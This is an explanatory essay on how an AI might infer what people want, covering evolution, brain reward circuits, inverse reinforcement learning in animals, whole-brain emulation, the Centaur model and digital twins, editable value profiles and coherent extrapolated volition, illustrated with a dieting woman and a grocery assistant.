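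The research group Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest training runs of 2025, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. If the largest run grew fourfold every year, it would take about 24 years to reach Cotra's figure. Developers have built very capable AI without repeating evolution, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest as a guide to building such systems. It is still relevant to anyone who wants to learn about human goals by simulating evolution, but Cotra's figure is probably too low for that purpose because it counts only the work done by nervous systems. The simulation would also need a world for the animals to live in, with weather, plants, parasites and other animals, and the simulations of Singh and colleagues show how much the details of a world can affect which rewards are best.

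Even with unlimited computing power, a second run of evolution might not produce anything like people. Shulman and Bostrom noted that the existence of intelligent life on Earth is weak evidence that evolution usually produces it. Any creatures able to consider the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, however rare that was.

The best experimental evidence about repeating evolution comes from bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, freezing samples at regular intervals. All twelve changed in many of the same ways, including growing faster and developing larger cells. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat the citrate in the flasks, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. The other eleven still hadn't done so tens of thousands of generations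 later.

In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) thawed samples from earlier generations of the exceptional population and let them evolve again. Some of the restarted populations evolved the ability to use citrate, but only those that began from samples taken after about generation 20,000. An earlier change that didn't itself let the bacteria eat citrate had made the later one possible.

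In 2016, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich challenged the idea that the ability to use citrate was so hard for *E. coli* to evolve. They reported that when they grew the bacteria with citrate as nearly the only food, mutants that could use it appeared repeatedly, in as few as 12 generations. So history seems to matter less when conditions strongly favour a particular change.

The same may be true of wants. Any animal that has to find food will probably evolve something like hunger, and any animal that can be injured will probably evolve something that makes it avoid injury, so a second run of evolution might well produce both. It seems much less likely to produce a creature that eats cake late at night and regrets it the next morning, because that requires a particular kind of brain and a particular culture as well as an appetite for sugar.

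Starting the simulation later would improve the odds, as it did for the bacteria. A simulation that began with the people of 50,000 years ago would at least contain human beings. But Lenski could restart from frozen samples, and nobody has a complete record of those people's brains, habits and surroundings. Anyone with such a record would already know most of what the simulation was meant to discover about human nature, and would still have to model the culture and upbringing of the woman in the kitchen.

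## Inferring goals from the brain's reward and learning systems

The mechanisms that evolution produced to make some things pleasant and others painful are at work in living brains, so an AI could try to model them directly without rerunning evolution.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose starting with the values people share with other mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Their account of mammalian values comes from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who list seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each links typical behaviour to particular brain regions. When a young animal loses its mother, for example, the panic and grief system causes distress that drives it to seek company again. Most of these regions lie beneath the cortex, the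 brain's folded outer layer, which differs much more between species.

Sarma and Hay expect this to give value learning a better prior, so that a system could learn from fewer examples. This matters most when the system is already acting in the world. In their example, a household robot knows that the family's pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that expected mammals to form attachments could avoid cooking the pet without first having to make that mistake.

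They also suggest that many conflicts between people would look less serious at a deeper level. Two friends who can't choose between an Indian and an Italian restaurant may discover that one wants spicy food and the other wants noodles, so they can eat Thai. But a liking for noodles isn't one of the seven systems, and knowing that both friends have a seeking system wouldn't help them choose a restaurant. It wouldn't help the grocery assistant either, since the same system may drive both the woman's trips to the fridge and her search for low-calorie recipes. Someone would still have to explain how general drives turn into particular wants.

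Researchers also disagree about the drives themselves. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) acknowledges the rival view of Lisa Feldman Barrett and others that people largely construct emotions through social inference, and calls for a project to replicate the key findings before anyone designs AI around them. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) divides human values differently, treating human elaborations of the shared rewards, such as storytelling and gift-giving, as a separate part.

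### How innate rewards could produce learned wants

In the magazine *Asterisk*, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone explains AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's theory of how general drives become particular wants. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. One, the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. It starts with largely random connections and learns during a person's life to understand the world, make plans and predict how well they will work. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports Byrnes's rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch in this way.

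The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits largely specified by genes. It produces innate reactions and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. It also has its own crude senses. One circuit might react to anything that scuttles like a spider, so it would respond to a centipede and miss a spider that kept still.

A circuit this crude couldn't recognise a diet. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect the two subsystems. Each assessor learns which patterns of activity in the learning subsystem go with a particular innate reaction. When a spider appears and someone's heart races, an assessor learns which thoughts accompanied the reaction. Later, hearing that a spider is behind them can make their heart race even though they can't see it.

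Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, uses these parts to explain why people want others to admire them. His own example has no diet in it, but the same steps would apply if the woman told a colleague she admired that she had given up dessert:

1. The colleague turns and looks her in the eye. A detector in her brainstem responds to the eye contact and signals that another person is present.
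2. The signal draws her attention to the colleague and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of her own body. Any feelings that her cortex represents at that moment are the ones she attributes to the colleague, who looks pleased.
3. An assessor that learned from her own pleasure responds to this pattern too. Because the other-person signal is on, her steering subsystem registers the pleasure as someone else's.
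4. She likes the colleague, so the steering subsystem produces a reward.
5. Her learning subsystem picks up what led to the reward. She comes to want the colleague's admiration, and dieting becomes attractive as a way to get it.

Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams, but a simplified formula for the reward would be

reward = f × a × p.

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if they seem unhappy. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a measures how important the encounter feels. When an enemy looks miserable, f and p are both negative, so the reward is positive. Byrnes explains spite this way. (He doesn't think that a only multiplies the reward, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.)

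The same circuit would make a person find a friend's pleasure rewarding whatever its cause, which amounts to compassion. It would also make the person want to be admired, because people who make eye contact with her are usually thinking about her, so much of the pleasure that the circuit rewards is pleasure about her.

Marblestone cites some evidence for the two subsystems. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts most of the detailed innate rules. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Neither finding tests the social circuit, which Byrnes calls speculative. He notes that rats will release a trapped companion if they feel friendly towards it, but concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this,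 such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

### How much the genome can specify

Some arithmetic shows why so much has to come from learning. Each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record. The human genome has about 3.1 billion such positions, or base pairs, so it can hold at most

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits.

That is 775 megabytes, so a phone with 128 gigabytes of storage could hold more than 160 genomes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing one bit for each would take about 16,000 times as much space as the genome. Genes therefore can't list the brain's connections and have to work through rules for growth and learning.

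The calculation doesn't show that innate drives are simple, because short instructions can have complicated results and an embryo's development also depends on its cells and surroundings.

Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't connect a reward directly to a concept that a person learns. A larger genome wouldn't remove this obstacle. Turner compares the genome to engineers who want to reward an AI according to how many trees it believes there are. They can't write the code for this before training, because they don't know which parts of the AI will come to represent trees.

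If concepts end up in roughly the same place in most brains, genes could specify where to find them. Turner replies that people born blind use parts of their brains very differently and still care about others. A circuit that relied on the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains.

This is a good argument against a fixed location, but a circuit can find a concept without being given its location. Byrnes's assessors only have to learn which neurons are active when an innate detector responds. A reader of Turner's essay also pointed out that the emotional circuits are older than the cortex, which learns partly by predicting signals from the body. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can therefore cause fear. Turner once put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

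If Byrnes is right, genes can influence what a person learns to want without specifying it. The connection between an innate reward and a concept such as dieting forms during her life, so nobody could find it in her DNA.

### What the reward system leaves out

Even with a complete description of the woman's steering subsystem, an AI couldn't tell that she would want to diet. If the colleague she admired had run a baking club, the same circuit might have made her want to bake cakes.

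Byrnes uses a similar idea to explain why some people care a lot about admiration while others mainly feel compassion. He imagines Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision but does react when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit is mostly active when others are thinking about her, so she learns to want their admiration. Someone who notices people across the room but finds eye contact overwhelming would tend to learn compassion instead. Byrnes suggests that this second description may fit many autistic people.

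In songbirds, the reward depends on experience. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises thousands of times. As Mineault and colleagues describe, its dopamine neurons become more active when its song sounds better than expected and less active when it sounds worse. Marblestone adds that the bird's brain suppresses these error signals when it sings to a mate. A scientist who knew all the bird's innate circuits might work out that it finds it rewarding to match its tutor's song, but wouldn't know the song.

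To calculate the woman's wants from her innate rewards, an AI would need a great deal of her history. In 2006, researchers estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 30 years of 16-hour days, one eye would send about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or a million times what the genome can hold. Most of this is repetition, and she has forgotten nearly all of it. But a few moments, such as the colleague's approving look, may have mattered a lot, and nobody recorded them. Of Pope's three facts about her (her learning process, reward circuitry and environment), the environment is in practice the hardest to obtain.

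### Inferring rewards from behaviour and neurons

Researchers can try to avoid this problem by inferring an adult's present rewards from behaviour or brain activity, but Mineault and colleagues explain why this is difficult. The brain has many kinds of reward, including food, sleep and affection, and their strength changes with need. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being so once they have had enough. The reward from food never disappears completely, perhaps because the body can store energy as fat. Rewards also change with age and social setting, so a fixed reward function won't describe even one person.

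Dopamine offers one way in. Many dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, the difference between how well things went and how well the animal expected them to go:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here δ is the error, r is the reward, V is the value the animal expects from a situation, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Someone who measured δ and knew the expected values could solve the equation for r. But suppose the woman expects a slice of cake worth 5, eats it, and expects nothing more. The error is 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. A food she doesn't care about and expects nothing from also gives an error of zero. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to surprise her or find out what she expected. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal.

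*NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022) applied inverse reinforcement learning to rats that had to hold a lever for 1.6 seconds, until they felt a vibration, and then let go within 0.6 seconds to get sugar water. It inferred a reward function from the rats' behaviour, then trained a neural network to estimate those rewards from recordings of 30 neurons in one rat and 33 in another. On new recordings, the method predicted the time of release to within a fifth of a second in 36% of trials for the first rat and 44% for the second. A network that predicted the actions directly was that accurate in 21% and 34% of trials, and random guessing was in 4% and 12%.

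The inferred rewards were useful for prediction here. The reward functions also reproduced the rats' pattern of release times exactly, but this is no evidence that the rats were pursuing those rewards. Kalweit and colleagues cite a proof that their method can exactly reproduce any pattern of behaviour. We know that the rats wanted sugar water because the experimenters trained them with it. The neurons were also in an area that plans movements, so their activity may have reflected what the rats were about to do more than what they wanted.

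Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, allowed for goals that change from moment to moment. They analysed the behaviour of ten thirsty mice exploring a labyrinth of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. They fitted three reward functions, which they named water, home and explore, and estimated which one a mouse was following at each step. On behaviour not used for fitting, the method's log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method. If these are averages per step, the new method typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for the earlier one.

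These goals seem plausible, but the researchers already knew a lot about the mice. They chose to look for three goals partly because the task had two obvious ones, finding water and going home. The name "home" also doesn't show whether a mouse heads for the entrance because it likes it there or because it is afraid of the rest of the maze.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) compared the rewards they inferred from mouse behaviour with dopamine levels. Their data came from 159 recordings of mice roaming freely without any explicit reward. They divided the behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred how rewarding it was to switch from one type to another. The average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine levels in part of the striatum, so each accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.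 This is better evidence than a good fit to behaviour, because the inferred rewards could have failed to match the dopamine measurements, but it is weak. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their method finds the one true reward function.

All these studies used small, simplified worlds. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a way to calculate rewards that change over time, but the calculation is practical only when the animal's situations and actions fall into separate categories. A woman deciding whether to open the fridge is in a much more varied situation than a mouse at a junction.

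Another approach is to infer what the brain trains itself to do by testing which artificial networks resemble it. Mineault and colleagues report a study in which one network had learned to predict the next word and another to translate German into English. The two networks' internal activity predicted equally well how the brains of people who spoke only English responded to podcasts. The resemblance therefore couldn't show which task, if either, the brain had trained on. On nine sets of vision data, scores for resemblance to the brain hardly changed in six years, while other AI benchmarks improved rapidly.

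### Copying a whole brain

A whole-brain emulation is a simulation detailed enough to behave as the original brain would. An emulation of an adult would include the effects of everything she had learned, so nobody would have to reconstruct her childhood. In 2018 Sarma and colleagues recommended starting with simple animals. The table shows how far researchers have got.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Simulated | Behaviour reproduced |
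|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system (1986) | 136 neurons and a body (2024) | Zigzagging towards food |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain (2024); a male's whole central nervous system (2025) | The central brain, with simplified neurons (2024) | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) | About 10 million neurons of the cortex, with approximate wiring (2025) | None |
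| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex (2024) | Up to 86 billion simplified neurons, with coarse wiring from brain scans (2024) | None |

A wiring map of the worm C. elegans isn't enough to predict how its neurons affect one another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with.

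The most impressive results come from simulating the fly's brain. When Philip Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in their model, it predicted which other neurons would respond and help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But the brain model only selected and steered the movements, while separate software controlled the legs. The model also left out internal states such as hunger, which is a serious omission if the aim is to infer the fly's goals.

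The mouse simulation ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and had about 26 billion synapses, but it didn't copy any particular mouse. Researchers have mapped only about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain in full detail.

The data may be a bigger obstacle to simulating a human brain than the computing. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that real-time emulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simplified neurons were enough, 10²² if it had to include the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10²⁵ if it also had to include the cell's chemistry. Several supercomputers already exceed the lowest figure. But the images of one mapped cubic millimetre of human brain take up 1,400 terabytes, so images of a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes. Researchers also have to cut preserved tissue into very thin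 slices to map it, so they couldn't ask the woman whether she wanted dessert after scanning her brain. Mineault and colleagues expect that detailed whole-brain simulations are probably many years away.

Even a good emulation might not predict what she does on a particular evening, because small errors can grow in a chaotic system. It would show what a person very like her tends to do. Someone would still need the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe to decide which parts of her brain count as preferences and which as mistakes.

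Emulating a person might also harm the emulation. Suppose the assistant tested her reaction to cake by running the five hours from six to eleven a thousand times. If the emulation is conscious, the runs would add up to more than 200 days of hunger, temptation and perhaps shame, and each would end by deleting a person who expected to wake up the next morning. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime".

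Some scientists deny that an emulation on an ordinary computer could be conscious. Integrated information theory, for instance, ties consciousness to the machine's physical structure rather than the program it runs. But the theory is unproven, and an emulation that behaved like the woman would presumably insist that it was suffering. Sandberg argued in 2014 that researchers should assume an emulation could have any mental property of the original, and treat it accordingly.

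Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. A similar measure might spare an emulation of the woman her hunger and shame, but the emulation would then no longer show whether she would eat the cake.

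## Inferring goals with models trained on human behaviour

Some of the best current predictors of human choices are language models that researchers have trained further on records of what people chose. These models contain no model of the brain and require no brain scans, so they avoid most of the obstacles to copying a brain, but they learn only from what people did and said.

### How Centaur learned to predict choices

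The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out in words. Each record covers one person's whole session, giving the instructions and then, for each round, what the person saw, which key they pressed and usually what they won.

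At each choice in a record, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. If it gave the person's actual response the probability p, its penalty is

−ln p.

The penalty is 0 if the prediction was certain and correct, about 0.69 if p was one half, and 2.3 if p was one tenth. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Binz and colleagues counted only the penalties for human responses, so Centaur was not trained to complete the instructions. They kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained small added components, equal to 0.15% of its size, for about five days on one processor.

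Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. Its average penalty on the new participants was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. These penalties mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what a person actually did, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

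This comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Psychologists usually fit a model to each person separately, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out, but this comparison used one set of parameters for everybody.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that weren't in its training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which players choose spaceships to look for treasure on other planets. When another study replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur's penalty was 0.51 and the specialised model's was 0.61. In a game with three options instead of the two in similar training games, the penalties were 0.42 and 0.98. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

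### What the critics found

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. People can usually remember about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), and Bowers could also prompt it to respond within a millisecond. Peters (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*, adds that Centaur either remembered a whole list or forgot all of it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but has a quite different mechanism.

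Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in people's past choices and makes little use of the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without any description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models once the past choices were removed.

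Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the records of the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or kept only the keys that people had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it had only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions, since otherwise it would have answered J when told to.

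The order to answer J seems a weak test, because the records still showed people pressing other keys, and anyone predicting those people would expect them to keep ignoring the order. The result with only the keys is more worrying. Even so, Centaur did significantly worse on every altered version than on the full records, so it must have used some of what Liu and Ding removed.

A larger study gives more reason to think that such models use the content of the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They then substituted generic wording for what people had seen and won, but left the choices in place. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, though some of the loss may have occurred because the altered records looked strange. The models also depended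 on the order of the rounds in a task where earlier responses determined what came next, but not in one where the rounds were independent.

Namazova and colleagues raise a different problem. A model can predict each choice well without being able to behave like a person. Suppose the woman keeps to her diet for 50 days and then gives up for the next 50. A model that always predicts she will do the same as the day before is right on 98 of the 99 days after the first, and wrong only on the day she gives up, which would tell us most about her. But if it has to generate her behaviour on its own, it keeps her on the diet forever.

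They found something similar when they ran Centaur by itself. In one game, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur often adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted individual choices less accurately but came closer to switching as it should have. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's average score and level of exploration were close to people's in the same kind of game. Both results could be correct, because a player can get a typical score without making typical choices.

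Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of the human mind should rule out creatures whose memories grow clearer with time, or who learn to repeat actions that bring no reward, but Centaur's training would probably also work on records of their behaviour.

Marcel Binz readily agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, but hoped it could serve as a benchmark for theories (The New York Times, 2025). His team's paper gives an example of how this might work. People chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in all of them people had sided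 with a better expert against the majority. The researchers then combined the two parts of the rule into a weighted average, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was simple enough to understand.

This is a useful way to learn how people choose, which a value learner needs to know. But Centaur itself provides only probabilities of choices, so it does not resolve the ambiguity between planners and rewards.

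### Simulating particular people

Psych-101 contains little information about who the participants were, so Centaur mostly has to tell them apart by their earlier choices in the same session. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person would.

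The simulations gave the same answer as the real person about 69% of the time. That sounds mediocre, but people don't always agree with themselves either. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = 69% / 81% ≈ 0.85.

Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored about 0.71. The interview-based simulations did less well in economic games, with a normalised correlation of 0.66.

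Dividing a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency is fairer than expecting it to predict random slips, but the resulting score is easy to misread. Suppose a man answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. He repeats his earlier answers half the time, and any guess about him is also right half the time, so even the worst simulation of him gets a perfect score of 1.

Nor is 1 the highest possible score. Suppose the woman has a settled answer to every yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer one time in ten by mistake. Her answers on two occasions match if she makes no mistake or makes one both times, which has the probability

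0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A simulation that always gave her settled answer would match her 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10.

The calculation also treats every change of answer as noise, including the woman's change of mind between breakfast and eleven at night, which a grocery assistant needs to understand.

Oh and Gobet suggest another way to estimate how predictable people are. Their fourteen models varied a hundredfold in size, but the eight they could compare most fairly performed almost equally well on new participants in familiar experiments. Randomness in people's choices seems to limit how well the models can predict them. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit might instead come from the training method, in which case a better method could make more accurate predictions.

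### Digital twins and where they fail

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. Twins built from these answers matched people on about 72% of repeated questions, while people matched their own earlier answers on 82%. The normalised accuracy was about 0.88, slightly higher than in Park's study.

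A larger test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025), was much less encouraging. It compared real people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2. Detailed information about each person helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

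A twin can be this accurate despite such a low correlation when most people give the same answer. Suppose 90% of people say they want to eat more healthily. A twin that gives this answer for everybody is right 90% of the time, but you can't use its answers to identify the exceptions. Knowing what most people want is useful to an assistant with a new customer, but much less useful for deciding whether this woman is one of the people who would rather have the cake.

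Another weakness is that these models can overestimate small effects. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, but they tended to be too large. If a warning label on a cake would change the minds of two buyers in a hundred, an assistant that relied on simulated buyers might expect it to change many more.

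The twins in the mega-study were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Psych-101 has a related gap, since most of its participants come from rich Western countries. Interviews may help, because Park and colleagues found that accuracy differed less between racial and political groups when their simulations used interviews than when they used demographic details.

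Models also have trouble with questions that divide people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of 1,618 real moral dilemmas and compared them with those of language models. The models matched the pattern of human judgements only where most people agreed, and did much worse as disagreement grew. This is a problem for any plan to have a machine use people's judgements about what counts as a mistake.

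New situations are perhaps the most serious difficulty. On familiar experiments, all fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models predicted people better than the best language model they had not trained on human choices, but on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three did. Larger models did clearly better on the new experiments, so this may improve. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur itself on a card-sorting task it had not trained on, in which players have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted people less well than a specialised model did, and when it played alone it made many more errors than people do.

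### The same choices, two different goals

Predicting what someone will choose, predicting what they will say they want, and inferring a goal that holds in a new setting are different tasks. An assistant might correctly predict that the woman will eat cake tonight, and that she will say in a survey that she wants to lose weight, without knowing what she really wants. Binz and colleagues mainly tested predictions of choices, and Park and colleagues mainly tested predictions of what people say.

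Inferring the goal is harder. Suppose the assistant has a record of 40 lunches at the woman's office. Dessert was available and a colleague she admires was present every time, and she refused dessert at 38 of the lunches. Perhaps she refuses because she wants to lose weight, or because she wants the colleague to admire her self-control. The table gives the probability that she refuses dessert under each hypothesis.

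| Her goal | Colleague present | Colleague absent |
|---|---|---|
| To lose weight | 95% | 95% |
| To win the colleague's admiration | 95% | 30% |

Both hypotheses give the recorded lunches the same probability, with an average penalty of about 0.20. Training a model to predict these lunches would therefore not favor either one. Testing the model on lunches held back from the same record wouldn't distinguish them, because the colleague was at those too, and recording another thousand lunches with the colleague wouldn't distinguish them either.

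Then the colleague takes a new job. If the woman wants to lose weight, she will probably refuse dessert tomorrow (with probability 0.95), but if she wanted admiration, she will probably eat it (with probability 0.70). Suppose the assistant thought the two goals equally likely. If she refuses dessert, the odds in favour of weight loss become 0.95 to 0.30, or about 3 to 1, and after three refusals in a row they are about 32 to 1. If she eats dessert on the first day, the odds are 14 to 1 in favour of admiration.

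The difference also matters for the weekly shopping. A cake eaten alone on a Friday night would interfere with losing weight but wouldn't harm her reputation at the office.

A model trained on the behaviour of millions of people might make a sensible guess before the colleague left, because it would have learned how others behave when no one is watching. This is an advantage over a model trained only on her lunches. But the guess would be based on other people, and she might be unusual.

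The new lunches are evidence only because the assistant had both goals in mind and circumstances happened to change so that the two goals would lead to different choices. The lunches still leave some uncertainty. If she keeps refusing dessert, she may want to lose weight, or she may have acquired a habit she would be glad to break.

### Profiles that people can correct

An assistant that can't decide between two goals could describe them to the woman and ask. Several groups have built systems that turn a person's past choices into a profile in ordinary language. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues have a language model compress someone's past ratings into a short description of their values, and then use the description to predict new ratings. They found that the original ratings contained the most information. But people can read a profile and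 object to it, which is hard to do with a list of ratings.

*From Weights to Words* tests whether such objections improve predictions. The researchers first had a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another, then group the reasons into ten dimensions. For films, these included humour, action and emotional depth. For moral dilemmas, they included privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers used a simple formula to estimate how much each dimension mattered to that person.

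The experiments involved 450 people for the dilemmas and 449 for the films. About a third of each group only made choices. For these participants, the ten named dimensions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the named ones also did at least as well as the ten dimensions that captured the most variation between the options. Putting the profile into words therefore seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all.

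After each choice, the other participants saw what the system had inferred from it and could correct it. One group could only keep or remove each statement, while the other could change how strongly it applied, from wanting to skip something to loving it. The table shows how many percentage points their corrections added to the accuracy of the named dimensions.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
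|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 (146 people) | −0.7 (151 people) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 (151 people) | +2.6 (146 people) |

The −0.7 is too small to distinguish from no effect. But all four groups preferred the profiles that included their corrections, and this preference was clear even among the people whose corrections to their film profiles had not improved the predictions.

This has at least two possible explanations. People may like a profile better because they helped to write it, or because it describes the person they would like to be. Or the corrections may be true but have little bearing on the choices in the test. For example, someone may sincerely want to watch more serious films and still pick the comedy every time. The results fit both explanations, since the experiment measured only how well the profiles predicted choices and how much people liked them.

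The study also didn't test whether the profiles hold in a new setting. The held-out choices came from the same session and were of the same kind as the others. Participants said which film they would rather watch but didn't have to watch it. For the dilemmas, they judged which action was more ethical or understandable, which may not be the action they would take. Corrections helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as it got more.

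Suppose the grocery assistant shows the woman a profile that says she "loves sweet food late at night", and she deletes that line. The assistant would probably predict her evening behaviour less accurately without it. She might have deleted it because she was embarrassed, or because she doesn't want it to affect her groceries. If she was only embarrassed, the assistant would be wrong to stop buying cake. But if she doesn't want it to affect her groceries, the edited profile would be a better guide to what to order, even though it is less accurate.

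## Predicting what people would want on reflection

Suppose the grocery assistant has correctly worked out everything that motivates the woman with the diet. She craves something sweet when she is tired, she enjoys her colleague's admiration, and she worries about her health. These motivations conflict, so the assistant still has to decide which to serve. It could serve the goals she would stand by after informed reflection. But she hasn't done that reflecting and may never do it, so the assistant would have to predict the result.

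### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the best-known version of this idea. In its example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses box A and asks a friend to hand it to him, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this second sense his volition.

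Working out someone's volition is usually harder. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Inspecting Fred's mind reveals that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should predict what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where these predicted wishes agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a mild and confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not a simple majority vote. In Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the imagined people also know everything the AI knows and have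 better self-control.

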